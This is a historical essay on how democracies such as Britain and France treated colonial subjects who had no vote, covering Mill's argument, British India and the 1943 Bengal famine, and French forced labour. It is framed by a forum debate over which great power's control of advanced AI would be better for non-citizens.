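# How democracies have governed people who could not vote for them, and what this suggests about advanced AI

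## The question and the terms

Democracies have often ruled people who could not vote for the government over them. Britain ruled India, France ruled Algeria and much of West Africa, and the United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898. After 1945 the same three powers occupied western Germany, and American forces ran Japan and Okinawa. The outcomes for these people ranged from famine and forced labour to land reform and fast economic recovery. The subject has come up again in debates about artificial intelligence because some people expect one state to gain a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone else.

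In April 2025 a poster on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, asked about this from the perspective of the people governed, in a post titled *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the US government. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, more cheaply than they can. The poster, who was neither American nor Chinese, assumed for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power controlled it, and asked what life under each would be like "in a weird transhuman future as a non-citizen".

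Several replies defended the United States by pointing to its institutions. One commenter listed voters, a free press, the courts and a large nonprofit sector. Another argued that American politics can change direction every four years, so ordinary people could correct their government while AGI was still new. These are good reasons for an American, but the poster has no vote there. Someone in Lagos or Lima would also need a reason to think that a government that answers to its own voters would look after people who can't vote for it. One commenter offered such a reason, that Americans are on the whole decent people who don't want an empire. Another had the opposite impression, that many Americans think they know what is good for everyone else.

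Other writers have since questioned the preference for an American lead in AI. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) wondered whether a non-American's preference for an American lead was "just selfish and downstream of my personal circumstances". OscarD kept the preference, mainly because liberal societies seemed more likely to keep improving their moral ideas and because most work on keeping AI under control has come from the West. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) acknowledges why investors and officials want the American laboratories to win, but asks what the rest of us get out of it. A commenter remarked that authoritarianism "is mostly a domestic question rather than foreign". If that is right, the way a state treats its own citizens is a poor guide to how it will treat anyone else, and much of the usual case for an American lead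 loses its basis.

Nobody can settle this by observation, since no state has yet held such a lead. But the missing step in the argument is an old one, and history bears on it. Democracies have held overwhelming power over outsiders, people whom a government rules or strongly affects but who cannot vote for it, and historians know a good deal about how democracies used that power. The comparison is loose, because even the strongest empire faced rivals and revolts and depended on local soldiers and clerks, but it is the closest record available. The record of democracies in particular matters because some proposals would put a coalition of democracies in charge of advanced AI.

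### Extraction, neglect and reconstruction

Extraction is rule that takes labour, taxes or resources from a population mainly for the ruler's benefit. Neglect is failure to protect or provide for a population the ruler could have helped. Reconstruction is spending and reform meant to restore a population's economy and self-government. Imperial governments routinely claimed to be improving their subjects, so stated intentions do little to tell these apart. Questions that an auditor could check are more useful.

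| What to check | Extraction | Neglect | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The population pays for its own rule, sometimes for the ruler's wars too | The population pays, and gets little back | The ruler's own taxpayers carry a real share |
| Who owes tax or labour | Heavy taxes, forced labour or compulsory crops, with the proceeds going abroad | Ordinary taxes, with little relief or schooling to show for them | Taxes stay in the territory, and nobody works under compulsion |
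| Who decides | Officials who answer to the ruling country, with settlers or companies close by | Distant officials with other business | Foreign officials at first, then elected local ones |
| Who eats in a crisis | The army and the export trade come first | Whoever can afford the price | The hungry, with food from abroad if necessary |
| When rule ends | No date | No date, or one that nobody prepares for | A date or a condition, with visible steps towards it |

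A government can show signs of extraction and neglect at once, for example by continuing to collect land tax during a famine. Neglect is the hardest of the three to prove, because it requires knowing what the ruler could have done with the ships, money and information officials had at the time. Reconstruction does not require generosity. A victor may rebuild a country to gain an ally or a customer, and the people living there are still better off than they would be under a victor who strips it.

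One population can go through all three. Over about four years, Germans in the French zone of occupation saw crews dismantle factories for reparations, lived on thin rations for years, and from 1948 received a share of American Marshall aid. It makes more sense to judge a period of rule than to give an empire or a ruling country a single label.

### How democratic the rulers were

Calling these powers democracies is fair enough for 1945. For much of the colonial period it is a stretch.

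Britain extended the vote slowly. According to Hachette Learning's *Reform acts*, the Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate (the people entitled to vote) from 366,000 to 650,000, around 18 per cent of adult men. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, uses each constituency's registers and gives a somewhat lower figure for the 1847 general election. At most 16.6 per cent of adult men in the United Kingdom were registered, and probably nearer 15 per cent, since some men qualified in several constituencies. No women were registered. Spychal concludes that the system of 1832 to 1868 "was not a democracy". His figures for Ireland show that a population can be formally represented and still be very nearly outsiders. Ireland had seats in the Westminster Parliament and was in the middle of the Great Famine, but at most 7.5 per cent of its men could vote, and in County Mayo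 only one in fifty could.

Parliament roughly doubled the number of male voters in 1867 and widened the vote again in 1884. All women and about 40 per cent of men still could not vote in the 1885 election, according to LSE's *History of General Elections*. Women gained the vote in 1918, with an age restriction meant to stop them outnumbering male voters, as Modern History Review's *Reform acts* explains. They gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

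France gave the vote to men much earlier and to women later. The Second Republic gave it to Frenchmen aged 21 and over by a decree of 5 March 1848, which the Archives départementales de Vaucluse describe as a restoration of universal male suffrage. France had begun conquering Algeria eighteen years earlier. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in 1851 and kept elections but managed them closely until his empire fell in 1870. Frenchwomen gained the vote through an ordinance of 21 April 1944, which de Gaulle's provisional government issued in Algiers, the capital of French Algeria. The ordinance did not extend to all the colonies, according to the Basque magazine Argia's *21 April 1944*. Archives départementales du Var's *Chronologie sur le droit de vote des femmes* dates Frenchwomen's first national ballot to 21 October 1945, months after France had taken over its zone of Germany.

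In the United States, the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 prohibited the states from denying the vote on grounds of race, and the Nineteenth, in 1920, did the same for sex. Southern states evaded the Fifteenth Amendment with poll taxes, literacy tests and violence, and most Black Southerners could not vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. When the United States acquired the Philippines, most American women had no vote, and several Southern states were striking Black men off the rolls. When it set out to make Japan a democracy in 1945, it was still excluding millions of its own citizens from voting.

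This limits what the colonial cases prove. A defender of democracy can say that an electorate of propertied men is hardly a test, and that the fuller democracies of 1945 governed occupied Germany and Japan much better. The timing fits, but the postwar years also brought a Soviet rival, great American wealth and occupied countries that already had industry, so the wider vote cannot be the whole explanation. Other dates count against the argument. British women had voted on equal terms for fifteen years when famine came to Bengal in 1943. Forced labour remained legal in France's African colonies until 1946, nearly a century after French men gained the vote. Widening the electorate at home was evidently not enough to protect people abroad, and the theory that leaders serve those who keep them in office gives no reason to expect it to be.

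### Mill on governing another people

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to explain why a free country governs other countries badly. He had worked in the London office of the East India Company, a trading company that had come to rule much of India. He joined in 1823, at seventeen, and stayed until the Crown took over the Company's territories in 1858. He drafted the Company's petition to Parliament against that change.

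Chapter 18 deals with dependencies, territories under another state's rule without equal representation in its legislature. Mill sorted them by what he took to be their level of civilisation. He thought Canada and the Australian colonies were fit to govern themselves, and by then they largely did, though Britain could still take them to war without asking. He thought giving them seats at Westminster was unworkable, because people half a world apart do not discuss things together and know little of one another's aims. He thought India was not ready for representative government at all. In his view, foreign rule there was legitimate only if it helped the population towards a higher stage of improvement, and he called rulers who did not even aim at this "selfish usurpers".

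Mill thought the obvious arrangement for India, a minister who answered to Parliament like any other, was about the worst available. Answering to voters works at home because the voters live with the results. A government that answers to one people for how it governs another is judged by voters who do not. Mill called that despotism, and doubted that a despotism of twenty million was any better than a despotism of one. But he was sure that despots who know nothing about their subjects are likely to be worse than despots who do.

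Mill argued that foreign officials have to learn slowly what any local person knows by instinct. They depend on informants without knowing whom to trust, and tend to trust whoever is most submissive. The public at home knows far less than the officials do. Mill wrote that India could be "mismanaged to almost any excess without attracting their notice", which is a good description of neglect. He also described extraction, writing that one people can keep another as "a human cattle farm" but cannot directly govern that other people for their own good.

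Mill expected closer attention from the public at home to do harm about as often as good. Sometimes the English wanted to press their own ideas on Indians. His example was the popular demand for Bible teaching in government schools, which parents would take for an attempt at conversion whatever assurances they had. More often the public took up the cause of English settlers, who most needed restraint because they had the arrogance of conquerors and none of the responsibility of office. The settlers also had friends at home, a common language with the public and access to the newspapers. A minister facing a settler campaign against some protection for Indians would usually find it safer to give way.

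Mill extended the argument to Spanish America, where the crown had tried sincerely, but without much success, to protect the native population from the colonists. He suspected that a crown answerable to Spanish public opinion would not have tried, because the public would have sided with its own relations. If he was right, history should show that outsiders fared worse where many citizens of the metropole, the ruling home country, lived among them and could make themselves heard at home, and worse still where the metropole was more democratic. He named the French in Algiers as one instance.

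Even sympathy for the subject people could go to the wrong ones. Those who reached the British press and Parliament were deposed princes and privileged landholders, while the poor they had oppressed, the "silent myriads", had no advocate. The one benefit Mill saw in control from London was publicity. He thought officials behave somewhat better when they might have to defend themselves in public, provided that a few people in the audience understand the issues.

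Mill's remedy was to have a permanent body of experts govern India, with the cabinet of the day keeping only a right of inspection and a veto. Officials would enter young by competitive examination and work their way up in India. Only the viceroy would come from outside the service, so that he had no friends in it to favour. Mill argued that such a body would have no interests to consider except those of the governed, and could speak for them when ministers gave in to settlers. He conceded that this was "a choice of imperfections". His model was the East India Company in its last decades, which he thought Britain had destroyed without understanding its value.

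Mill was hardly a neutral judge of the East India Company, his old employer. By then its shareholders drew a fixed dividend of 10.5 per cent, paid from Indian revenues. Misrule could not increase a fixed dividend, which supports part of his case, but Indians were still paying for the benefit of investors in Britain. His remedy is also weaker than his diagnosis. If responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, as he says, then the governed should naturally have the vote. He turns to experts instead only because he believes Indians are not ready for it, and he leaves the rulers to judge when they are, with no test and no date. Without that belief, most of the chapter reads as a case against holding dependencies at all.

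## British India: taxation, famine and limited reform

### Government from London

The Government of India Act of 1858 ended the East India Company's rule and gave its powers to a Secretary of State for India, a cabinet minister who answered to Parliament. Mill had thought this about the worst arrangement available. The permanent experts he favoured survived in a weaker form, as a Council of India that advised the minister and had a say over spending, but the minister could overrule it on most other business. In India, the Viceroy, whom London usually appointed for about five years, governed some 250 million people through the Indian Civil Service, which had about a thousand officials. They entered by competitive examination, as Mill had recommended, but the examination was held only in London until 1922. In 1914, about one in twenty of these officials was Indian.

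Parliament could have stopped almost anything these officials did, but it seldom tried. The House of Commons does much of its scrutiny when it votes money, and it voted almost none for India because Indian taxes covered the cost. Ministers had to present Indian accounts every year, but the House usually debated them near the end of the session, with few members present. Members who wanted to censure a minister would normally move to cut his salary, but they couldn't do this to the Secretary of State for India until the reform of 1919, because his salary came from Indian revenue.

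Members of Parliament did pay attention when their own voters had something at stake. Lancashire, unlike Bombay, elected members, and its cotton mills sold heavily to India. In 1896 the government of India, under pressure from London, set a duty of 3.5 per cent on imported cotton cloth and charged Indian mills the same rate on their own cloth, so that the import duty would give them no advantage. The charge on Indian mills lasted until the mid-1920s.

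### Taxes and the drain

In the first years of Crown rule, about half the government's revenue came from land. Officials set what each estate or village owed and collected it in cash. They could postpone or reduce the demand after a bad harvest, but did not always do so. Much of the rest came from opium and a salt tax that took a larger share of income from the poor. The army was the largest expense, at roughly a third of the budget before 1914. The 1858 Act forbade spending Indian money on campaigns beyond India's borders unless Parliament agreed or India faced invasion, and Parliament tended to agree. When Indian troops fought in Abyssinia in 1867, India kept paying their normal wages and Britain paid only the extra costs.

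India also sent money to London every year for the "home charges". These covered interest on loans, government-guaranteed returns to railway shareholders, pensions for retired officers and officials, military stores and the running of the India Office. India owed this money in pounds but collected its taxes in rupees. Between the 1860s and 1899 the rupee fell from about ten to the pound to about fifteen, so paying the same bill in pounds took about 50% more rupees.

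Dadabhai Naoroji, a Bombay mathematician who went into business in London, called these transfers a drain on India. Daunton (2023) quotes his complaint that each new department opened in the name of progress became "so much new provision for so many more Europeans". When these Europeans retired, they took their experience home, while educated Indians had nowhere to use their schooling. Naoroji also calculated that India paid twice as much tax as England in proportion to its income. He won a seat in the House of Commons in 1892 (Live History India, *Naoroji’s ‘Drain of Wealth’ Approach*), which gave India an advocate there. But he represented a London constituency, whose voters removed him three years later.

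By 1901 Naoroji put the drain at £30 million a year. Other estimates vary enormously, partly because they count different things. Nationalist writers tended to count India's whole export surplus, arguing that India got nothing back for it. Defenders of British rule replied that much of the money paid for real things, such as cheap loans and railway equipment. But Indians had no say in whether to buy these things or from whom, so even where India did get something, the price may not have been fair.

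Estimates of the drain also depend on whether they include interest. Naoroji quoted an earlier writer who took a drain of £3 million a year over thirty years, added compound interest at 12 per cent, and arrived at £723.9 million. Without interest, the total is £90 million. The economist Utsa Patnaik used the same method, at 5 per cent and over a far longer period, to reach her widely quoted total of $45 trillion. Such totals are much larger than India's loss in any year because they estimate what the money might have become if somebody had reinvested all of it at those rates for the whole period.

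The economic historian Angus Maddison compared India's export surplus with its income year by year, and found that the surplus was roughly 1 per cent of income between the late 1860s and 1930, and a little more at its peak. The economist Desai (2004) accepted that there was a drain to pay the home charges, and asked how much faster India would have grown without it. By his figures, income per head grew by between a half and one per cent a year from 1861 to 1900. On a rough calculation, if India had invested the whole 1 per cent at home, and each four rupees of capital had produced one more rupee of output a year, the economy would have grown a quarter of a percentage point faster, and incomes would have been about a fifth higher after seventy years. That is a large loss for a poor country, but far too small to explain why India was so much poorer than Britain.

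Low public spending may have mattered more. Maddison estimated that by the end of British rule the land tax had shrunk to about 1 per cent of national income, and all taxes together to about 6 per cent. The heavy land tax and the bills from London in Naoroji's time look like extraction, but British rule in the 1930s looks more like neglect, since the government collected little tax and did little beyond keeping order and paying its debts.

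### Railways, schools and death rates

The strongest evidence of benefit concerns the railways. India had more than 40,000 miles of track by 1930, according to MIT News. Donaldson (2018), in *Railroads of the Raj*, used colonial records to compare districts before and after a line reached them. Trade became cheaper, prices in different regions moved closer together, and real farm income rose by about 16 per cent in the average district. To test whether the British had simply built lines where farming was about to do well anyway, Donaldson examined more than 40,000 kilometres of lines that officials approved but never built, and found no such gains along those routes.

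This is good evidence that railways raised farm incomes. It does not show who within a district gained, or whether an Indian government would have built fewer lines. India also paid heavily for the railways. The early railway companies had a guaranteed return of 5 per cent, and Indian taxpayers made up any shortfall, so the companies had little reason to keep costs down.

A comparison within India is less favourable to British rule. Hundreds of princes kept their thrones under British supervision, and their states covered more than two-fifths of the country. Districts under direct British rule had more productive farms in later decades, but the British had picked much of the best land. To separate the effect of British rule from the quality of the land, the economist Lakshmi Iyer used a policy of Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general from 1848 to 1856. He annexed states whose rulers died without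 a natural heir, and whether a ruler did so in those years was largely a matter of chance. When Iyer used those deaths in her analysis, the farming advantage disappeared. The directly ruled districts also had fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence. The estimate rests on only a handful of annexed states. Because the princes were also under British power, the study compares two kinds of colonial rule and doesn't show how India would have fared without either.

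Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel tried to measure the overall harm of British rule. They used census figures that put the death rate at 37.2 per thousand in the 1880s and 44.2 in the 1910s. If the rate had stayed at its 1880s level, about 50 million fewer people would have died between 1891 and 1920. If it had instead matched the rate in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, about 165 million fewer would have died between 1881 and 1920.

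Both numbers depend on the baseline. Nobody has reliable death rates for India before British rule, and early modern England is a poor substitute because it had a different climate and different diseases. The smaller figure is easier to defend because it compares India with itself. But the 1880s fell between great famines, and the 1910s include the influenza of 1918, which killed at least 12 million people in India and tens of millions elsewhere. Poverty and poor health care made the influenza deadlier, and British rule bears some responsibility for both, but this does not mean it caused every death in the total. The figures do show that Indians were dying at appalling rates after sixty years of government from London, and that the rates had been rising.

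### The vote, in instalments

Britain extended the vote in India slowly, and kept the subjects it cared most about out of voters' reach.

| Act | Who could vote | What elected members controlled | What officials kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Small groups such as landowners, chambers of commerce and town councillors, with separate seats for Muslims | Nothing, though they could ask questions and propose resolutions | Everything |
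| 1919 | Just over 5 million people for the provincial councils, roughly one adult man in ten | Provincial education, public health and agriculture | Land revenue, police, courts and famine relief, and the whole central government |
| 1935 | About 30 million, a little over a tenth of the population | All provincial departments, unless the governor intervened | Defence, foreign affairs and most of the central budget |

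These votes had some effect. After 1919 the central legislature gained influence over tariffs, and the government dropped the charge on Indian cotton mills. In 1937 the first elections under the 1935 Act brought the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, to power in most provinces, and several ministries passed laws to protect tenants and debtors. In Bengal, where Muslim politicians had built their following among poor tenants, the ministry restricted moneylenders in 1940. British officials had long worried about rural debt, but ministers who needed tenants' votes acted faster.

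Voters never gained control of the central government. In September 1939 the Viceroy declared India at war without consulting the elected politicians, and the Congress ministries resigned in protest. Bengal's ministry, which Congress did not lead, stayed in office, so the province had elected ministers when famine came in 1943. They served under a British governor, the Viceroy in Delhi and the war cabinet in London.

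### Bengal, 1943

India suffered several great famines under Crown rule. The worst, in 1876–78, killed between 5.6 and 9.6 million people. Afterwards the government drew up famine codes, which set out the warning signs officials should look for and when they should open relief works. For over forty years before 1943 India had no great famine, and the smaller ones remained under control.

Bengal still had almost no food to spare. Ó Gráda (2010), in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, calculates that a normal rice crop supplied less than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or the equivalent. In March 1942 Japan took Rangoon and cut off Burmese rice, and other parts of India that had relied on Burma now bought from Bengal. The province had net rice imports of 296,000 tons in the first seven months of 1941 and net exports of 185,000 tons in the same months of 1942. That October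 a cyclone and three tidal waves struck the western districts, and a fungus called brown spot attacked the main winter crop. The government-appointed Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal* (1945) put the shortage for 1943 at about three weeks' supply.

The army meanwhile prepared for a Japanese landing. In the coastal delta, people travelled and moved goods mainly by river. From May 1942 officials removed boats there that could carry more than ten people. Of 66,563 such boats, only 20,417 were still there in November. Some owners had left to find work elsewhere, and officials had taken another 17,546 boats to holding stations, where many fell into disrepair. Fishermen lost their living. The Famine Inquiry Commission thought that better maintenance could have saved lives, because the boats could have carried grain in 1943. Officials also bought up rice in coastal districts to keep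 it from the Japanese. The commission thought this probably made farmers hold on to their grain, because it led them to think an invasion might be coming.

War spending pushed up prices. In 1940 Britain agreed to pay for Indian troops and supplies that it used for purposes other than India's defence, but it paid in credits in London, so the government of India printed rupees to cover the costs in the meantime. People with war work had money to spend, and farm labourers' wages fell far behind. Rice in Calcutta cost 10 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in November 1942 and twice that five months later. The price later reached 80 rupees in parts of eastern Bengal.

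The authorities protected Calcutta, where much of India's war industry was located. By December 1942 one employers' scheme was supplying cheap food to about a million workers and dependants. Industrial workers in the city did not lack food in 1943, and the commission found that only the rural poor starved.

Ministers and officials in Calcutta, Delhi and London insisted for months that Bengal had enough rice and that hoarders were hiding it. In June the provincial government sent local committees, with 30,000 temporary workers, to search the countryside, and in August 2,850 officers searched Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The government of India's own food department judged that the searches had achieved very little. It passed on the Bengal government's statement that the district stocks, just over 300,000 tons, were "in no sense 'surplus'", except to a negligible extent. *Woodhead Committee*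 (Indian Express, 1945) reported the commission's estimate that traders made 1.5 billion rupees in unusual profits on rice, or about a thousand rupees for every death it counted.

In January Lord Linlithgow, the Viceroy, told Bengal's chief minister to find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". In July he asked London urgently for grain. On 31 July Leo Amery, the Secretary of State for India, put the request to the war cabinet, which offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would wait at Colombo for instructions. General Auchinleck, who commanded the forces in India, told London that food imports mattered at least as much as munitions. On 24 September the war cabinet again refused to divert ships. Amery wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right that starving Bengalis mattered less to the war than starving Greeks,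 but that he made too little allowance for Britain's sense of responsibility to its empire. When Amery tried again in November, Churchill began by saying that Indians bred like rabbits and that Britain was paying them a million a day to do nothing about the war.

Historians disagree about how much Churchill was to blame. Ó Gráda concludes that the war cabinet knew of the shortage and chose not to act. Churchill's defenders reply that the Allies were short of ships everywhere, and that in April 1944 he asked President Roosevelt for ships to carry Australian wheat to India, which Roosevelt refused. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepted that Churchill was hostile to Indians, but doubted that his failure to send grain amounted to the "secret war" in the title of Madhusree Mukerjee's book. Newsinger, in *The Famished Raj*, criticises British historians for leaving the famine out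 of their accounts, and the economist Amartya Sen for explaining it without discussing any politician's decisions. The war cabinet's refusals to send grain are on record. In 1946 Britain rationed bread, partly so that it could feed the Germans in its occupation zone.

Relief came late even where food was available. District officers reported distress from early 1943, but the provincial government did not issue detailed relief instructions until August or appoint a relief commissioner until late September. It never formally declared a famine, and Ó Gráda notes that it did not have enough grain to provide the rations the codes required. At one stage it capped relief spending to save money. Conditions improved quickly after Lord Wavell became Viceroy in October and brought in the army to distribute food, and a good harvest followed in December. Epidemics, especially of malaria, kept killing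 people through much of 1944.

The death toll of the 1943 Bengal famine is uncertain because the village watchmen who recorded deaths were starving or had left for other work. Official figures showed 688,846 more deaths than usual in 1943. The Famine Inquiry Commission raised this to about a million and added the excess for early 1944, for a total of 1.5 million. It rejected a Calcutta anthropologist's estimate of 3.5 million because he had extrapolated from the worst districts. doc.surf's *Bengal famine of 1943* collects later estimates, which run from 0.8 to 3.8 million. Most scholars accept about 2.1 million.

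### How short was the food?

The commission blamed both a shortage and the rise in prices. It thought the Bengal government could largely have prevented the disaster, and faulted Delhi for being slow to move grain from provinces with a surplus. It hardly criticized London.

Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) shifted attention from the food supply to whether people could obtain food with the work, land or goods they had. A person can starve in a district full of rice if their wages no longer buy enough of it. By Sen's figures, Bengal had more food per head in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. War spending raised demand for rice, and labourers whose wages lagged behind its price could not buy enough.

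The historian Mark Tauger replied that the harvest had failed badly, and in 2011 he and Sen argued about it in the *New York Review of Books*. Tauger cited records from two rice research stations, hundreds of miles apart, where none of fifteen winter varieties resisted brown spot, a fungal disease, and yields often fell to a tenth of the previous year's. Sen answered that two stations could not represent twenty-seven districts. Tauger also objected that Sen had relied on crop forecasts, and Sen said that he had used the commission's corrected table. Tauger then pointed out that the correction changed the estimated area under the main crop but kept the forecast yield per acre. That is a serious objection, since the disease reduces yield, not area. *Professor Sen's version*, an essay by another critic, adds that even the estimates of area were subjective. But neither critic has a measured harvest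 for the whole province to replace Sen's figures.

Ó Gráda uses indirect evidence. If traders had been holding back great quantities of rice, prices should have collapsed when they released it after the December harvest, but they didn't fall that far. The searches had found no such stocks, and farmers sold land on a huge scale. He concludes that there was a real shortage, which Bengal could have managed in peacetime, though its size can no longer be determined. His comparison of twenty-four districts also gives Sen some support, since deaths did not follow the size of the crop loss. Eastern Bengal lost less of its harvest than the west but had more deaths, because it normally bought rice from elsewhere and trade had broken down.

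*Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019), by Mishra and colleagues, uses reconstructed soil moisture to link five of the six major famines since 1870 to drought, but not the famine of 1943. This rules out drought as the cause of the 1943 famine, but not a poor harvest, because cyclones and fungus damage crops in wet weather. The paper is still sometimes cited as proof that the famine was man-made.

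The dispute matters less for judging the government than its intensity suggests. If Sen is right, officials could have moved the rice Bengal already had to the people who needed it, and if Tauger is right, they needed to bring in more. London was slow to send more rice, and for months all three governments told the public that neither step was necessary.

### Would votes have prevented it?

Sen also argued that famines are unlikely in a functioning democracy with a free press, because newspapers expose them and governments that let people starve lose elections. Some evidence supports this mechanism. Ó Gráda cites research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, which found that relief since independence was more generous in Indian states where more people read newspapers and elections held politicians to account.

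Bengal's press was only partly free. Censors hid the scale of the cyclone damage until January 1943 because the details might have helped Japan. The *Statesman*, Calcutta's leading English-language paper, repeated the official line on hoarding until July. From August it published photographs of the dying, which made headlines around the world. In October it complained that censorship had kept news of the famine from the British public until about two weeks before. Ó Gráda suggests that a democracy at war might fail in the same way, and by that measure Britain, itself a democracy at war, failed in Bengal.

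Bengal's elected ministry is weak evidence against Sen's claim, because voters had very little hold on its ministers. Property and tax qualifications denied the vote to most of the landless labourers who starved. The province had held no general election since 1937, and by Ó Gráda's account the British authorities had helped to bring down one coalition in March 1943 because they preferred its successor.

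The long record fits Sen's argument less well. India went forty years without a great famine before it had anything like a democracy. *Famines in India* credits the end of drought famines around 1900 mainly to wider access to water. Of the five major droughts that Mishra and colleagues did not link to famine, two occurred under British rule. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* also notes that the famine of 1943–44 was India's last major one, but not the last in eastern Bengal, which later became Bangladesh. In 1974, a year after a general election, famine there killed 27,000 people by the government's count and as many as 1.5 million by an independent estimate. Defenders of Sen can answer that Bangladesh's democracy was new and already failing, but his argument becomes hard to test if it excludes every failing democracy.

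A more modest version of Sen's claim holds up better. The famine codes showed that officials who want to prevent famine can do so without elections, but elections and newspapers put pressure on officials who would rather use the money or ships for something else. That pressure protects only people whose votes affect who governs. All British adults could vote in 1943, but nobody in the war cabinet risked losing a seat over the famine in Bengal.

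The pressure came instead from Indian politics. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* describes how nationalists made a famine in one province a central part of their case for self-government. India became independent in August 1947, and every adult could vote in its first general election, in 1951–52.

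## French Algeria and French West Africa: citizens and subjects

Even the few Indians with a vote could not use it to choose the Parliament in London, which had the last word over them. But France gave some of its colonies seats in its own parliament, including Algeria and Senegal from 1848, with interruptions. In Algeria, until 1945, nearly all the voters for those seats were European settlers and Algerian Jews. In Senegal, the voters included several thousand Africans in four coastal towns. The French state ruled everyone else in both territories without their consent. This makes it possible to compare neighbours under the same government, only some of whom had a deputy in Paris.

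### Nationals without citizenship

French law separated nationality from citizenship. Most people in the colonies were French nationals, so they owed France obedience and often military service, but they were subjects rather than citizens. Citizens could vote, had the protection of the ordinary courts and lived under the French civil code. Subjects usually followed Islamic or customary law in family matters, and governors could make special rules for them by decree.

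In Algeria this arrangement dated from 1865. A Muslim man could apply for citizenship if he gave up Islamic law on marriage, divorce and inheritance. Most Muslims regarded this as abandoning their religion, and officials obstructed some applicants, so only a few thousand became citizens in this way over the next eighty years. France asked much less of other groups. An 1870 decree made about 35,000 Algerian Jews citizens, and an 1889 law did the same for locally born children of Spanish, Italian and Maltese settlers. In French West Africa, a federation of colonies stretching from Senegal to Niger, rules introduced in 1912 required applicants to read and write French and to have shown their loyalty. By the late 1930s only about 2,000 of its 15 million people had qualified.

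Subjects also lived under the indigénat, a set of punishments that officials could impose without a trial. Parliament gave these powers to administrators in Algeria in 1881, and the government extended them to Senegal and its dependencies in 1887. A district officer could fine or imprison subjects for things that were not offences for citizens, such as showing disrespect or leaving the district without a permit. He could also punish them for paying taxes late or missing labour service. In West Africa the usual limits were fifteen days in prison and a fine of 100 francs, but governors could order much longer detention. *Financing the African Colonial State* (van Waijenburg 2015) quotes the political scientist Crawford Young, who wrote that in the early days only officials' "practical capacity to enforce it" limited their authority. Parliament had passed the Algerian law as a temporary, seven-year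 measure, so elected deputies had regular opportunities to end the system, but they kept renewing it into the 1920s.

### Labour as a tax

European governments justified colonising Africa partly as a campaign against slavery, but their officials needed roads, porters and railways long before they could afford them. In the first years, officials tolerated slavery and used slaves on public works. Van Waijenburg cites an estimate that half the population of Guinea was still enslaved in the early 1900s. As slavery declined, officials relied on other kinds of compulsory labour.

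The most widespread form of forced labour was the *prestation*, an annual tax in the form of unpaid work. A decree of 1912 imposed it on healthy adult men in French West Africa, and a similar decree followed in French Equatorial Africa in 1915. Men who worked more than five kilometres from home were supposed to receive rations, and officials were not supposed to call men up in the busy farming season. Europeans and a few Africans with a French education could pay cash instead. Officials later offered this choice more widely, but few Africans used it.

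Forced labour was often much worse in practice than the decree allowed. The official requirement in West Africa was about eight days a year in the mid-1930s, but a British observer, E. J. Arnett, reported that for most men it came to thirty or forty. In 1914 an official in Côte d'Ivoire admitted that he had kept some men at work for several months without a break to build the roads his superiors wanted, so that they neglected their crops and famine followed. Marcel de Coppet, who became governor-general of French West Africa in 1936, toured the federation and saw violations "constantly and everywhere", including women and children on work sites. Every village owed days according to its registered population, so those who stayed had to work the days owed by those who had died or fled.

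For large projects, officials conscripted men for six months or a year at a time, usually far from home and at wages below what volunteers would have accepted. They told chiefs how many men to supply and could fine or dismiss chiefs who fell short. Chiefs often protected the sons of influential families and sent slaves or their descendants instead. The worst case was the Congo-Océan railway in Equatorial Africa, which France built between the early 1920s and 1934. Of roughly 127,000 recruits, more than 14,000 died. From 1926, colonial governments could also draft men whom the army had found fit but did not need, and put them on public works for up to three years. More than 50,000 of these men worked on the Office du Niger, an irrigation scheme for growing cotton in what is now Mali, at about half the usual daily wage.

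Van Waijenburg estimated the value of the *prestations* to colonial governments. She assumed that a fifth of the population were men liable to serve, multiplied their number by the official number of days, and valued each day at the wage the government paid unskilled labourers. If a colony of a million people required ten days a year and the daily wage was one franc, the labour would be worth two million francs. She then compared this value with the cash the government raised within the colony. Fourteen colonial reports record the total number of days demanded, and her estimates of those totals are about 8 per cent lower overall.

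| Value of unpaid labour as a share of cash revenue | 1913 or 1915 | 1920 | 1929 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oubangui-Chari (now the Central African Republic) | 142% | 58% | 16% | 41% |
| Chad | 97% | 31% | 29% | 51% |
| Niger | 57% | 31% | 27% | 9% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 50% | 24% | 11% | 21% |
| Guinea | 41% | 21% | 16% | 18% |
| Dahomey (now Benin) | 21% | 14% | 18% | 47% |
| Madagascar | 12% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

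In the earliest years, unpaid labour was worth at least a fifth of cash revenue in six of these seven colonies, and in one it was worth more than the entire cash revenue. In the published version, *Financing the African Colonial State* (2018), van Waijenburg concludes that labour was the largest component of early colonial budgets in most places. Labour's share fell in the 1920s because cash revenue grew, and it rose again in nine of the fifteen colonies between 1929 and 1934, when trade collapsed.

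She regards the figures as a minimum, since they leave out conscripts and the days officials demanded beyond the legal number. Compulsion also kept wages low, which reduces the value of each day in her calculation. Other errors make the figures too high, since men deserted and worked slowly, and governments would surely have hired fewer workers if they had had to pay them. The estimates therefore measure what the government took from people better than what it got built, because the men lost those days whether or not the roads were any good.

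British colonies in Africa also used forced labour. They demanded between thirty and sixty days a year, though they began paying for the work in the 1920s. In 1930 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention against forced labour, with many exceptions for public works. Britain ratified it quickly, but France did not do so until 1937 and continued to use forced labour after that.

### Who paid for the empire

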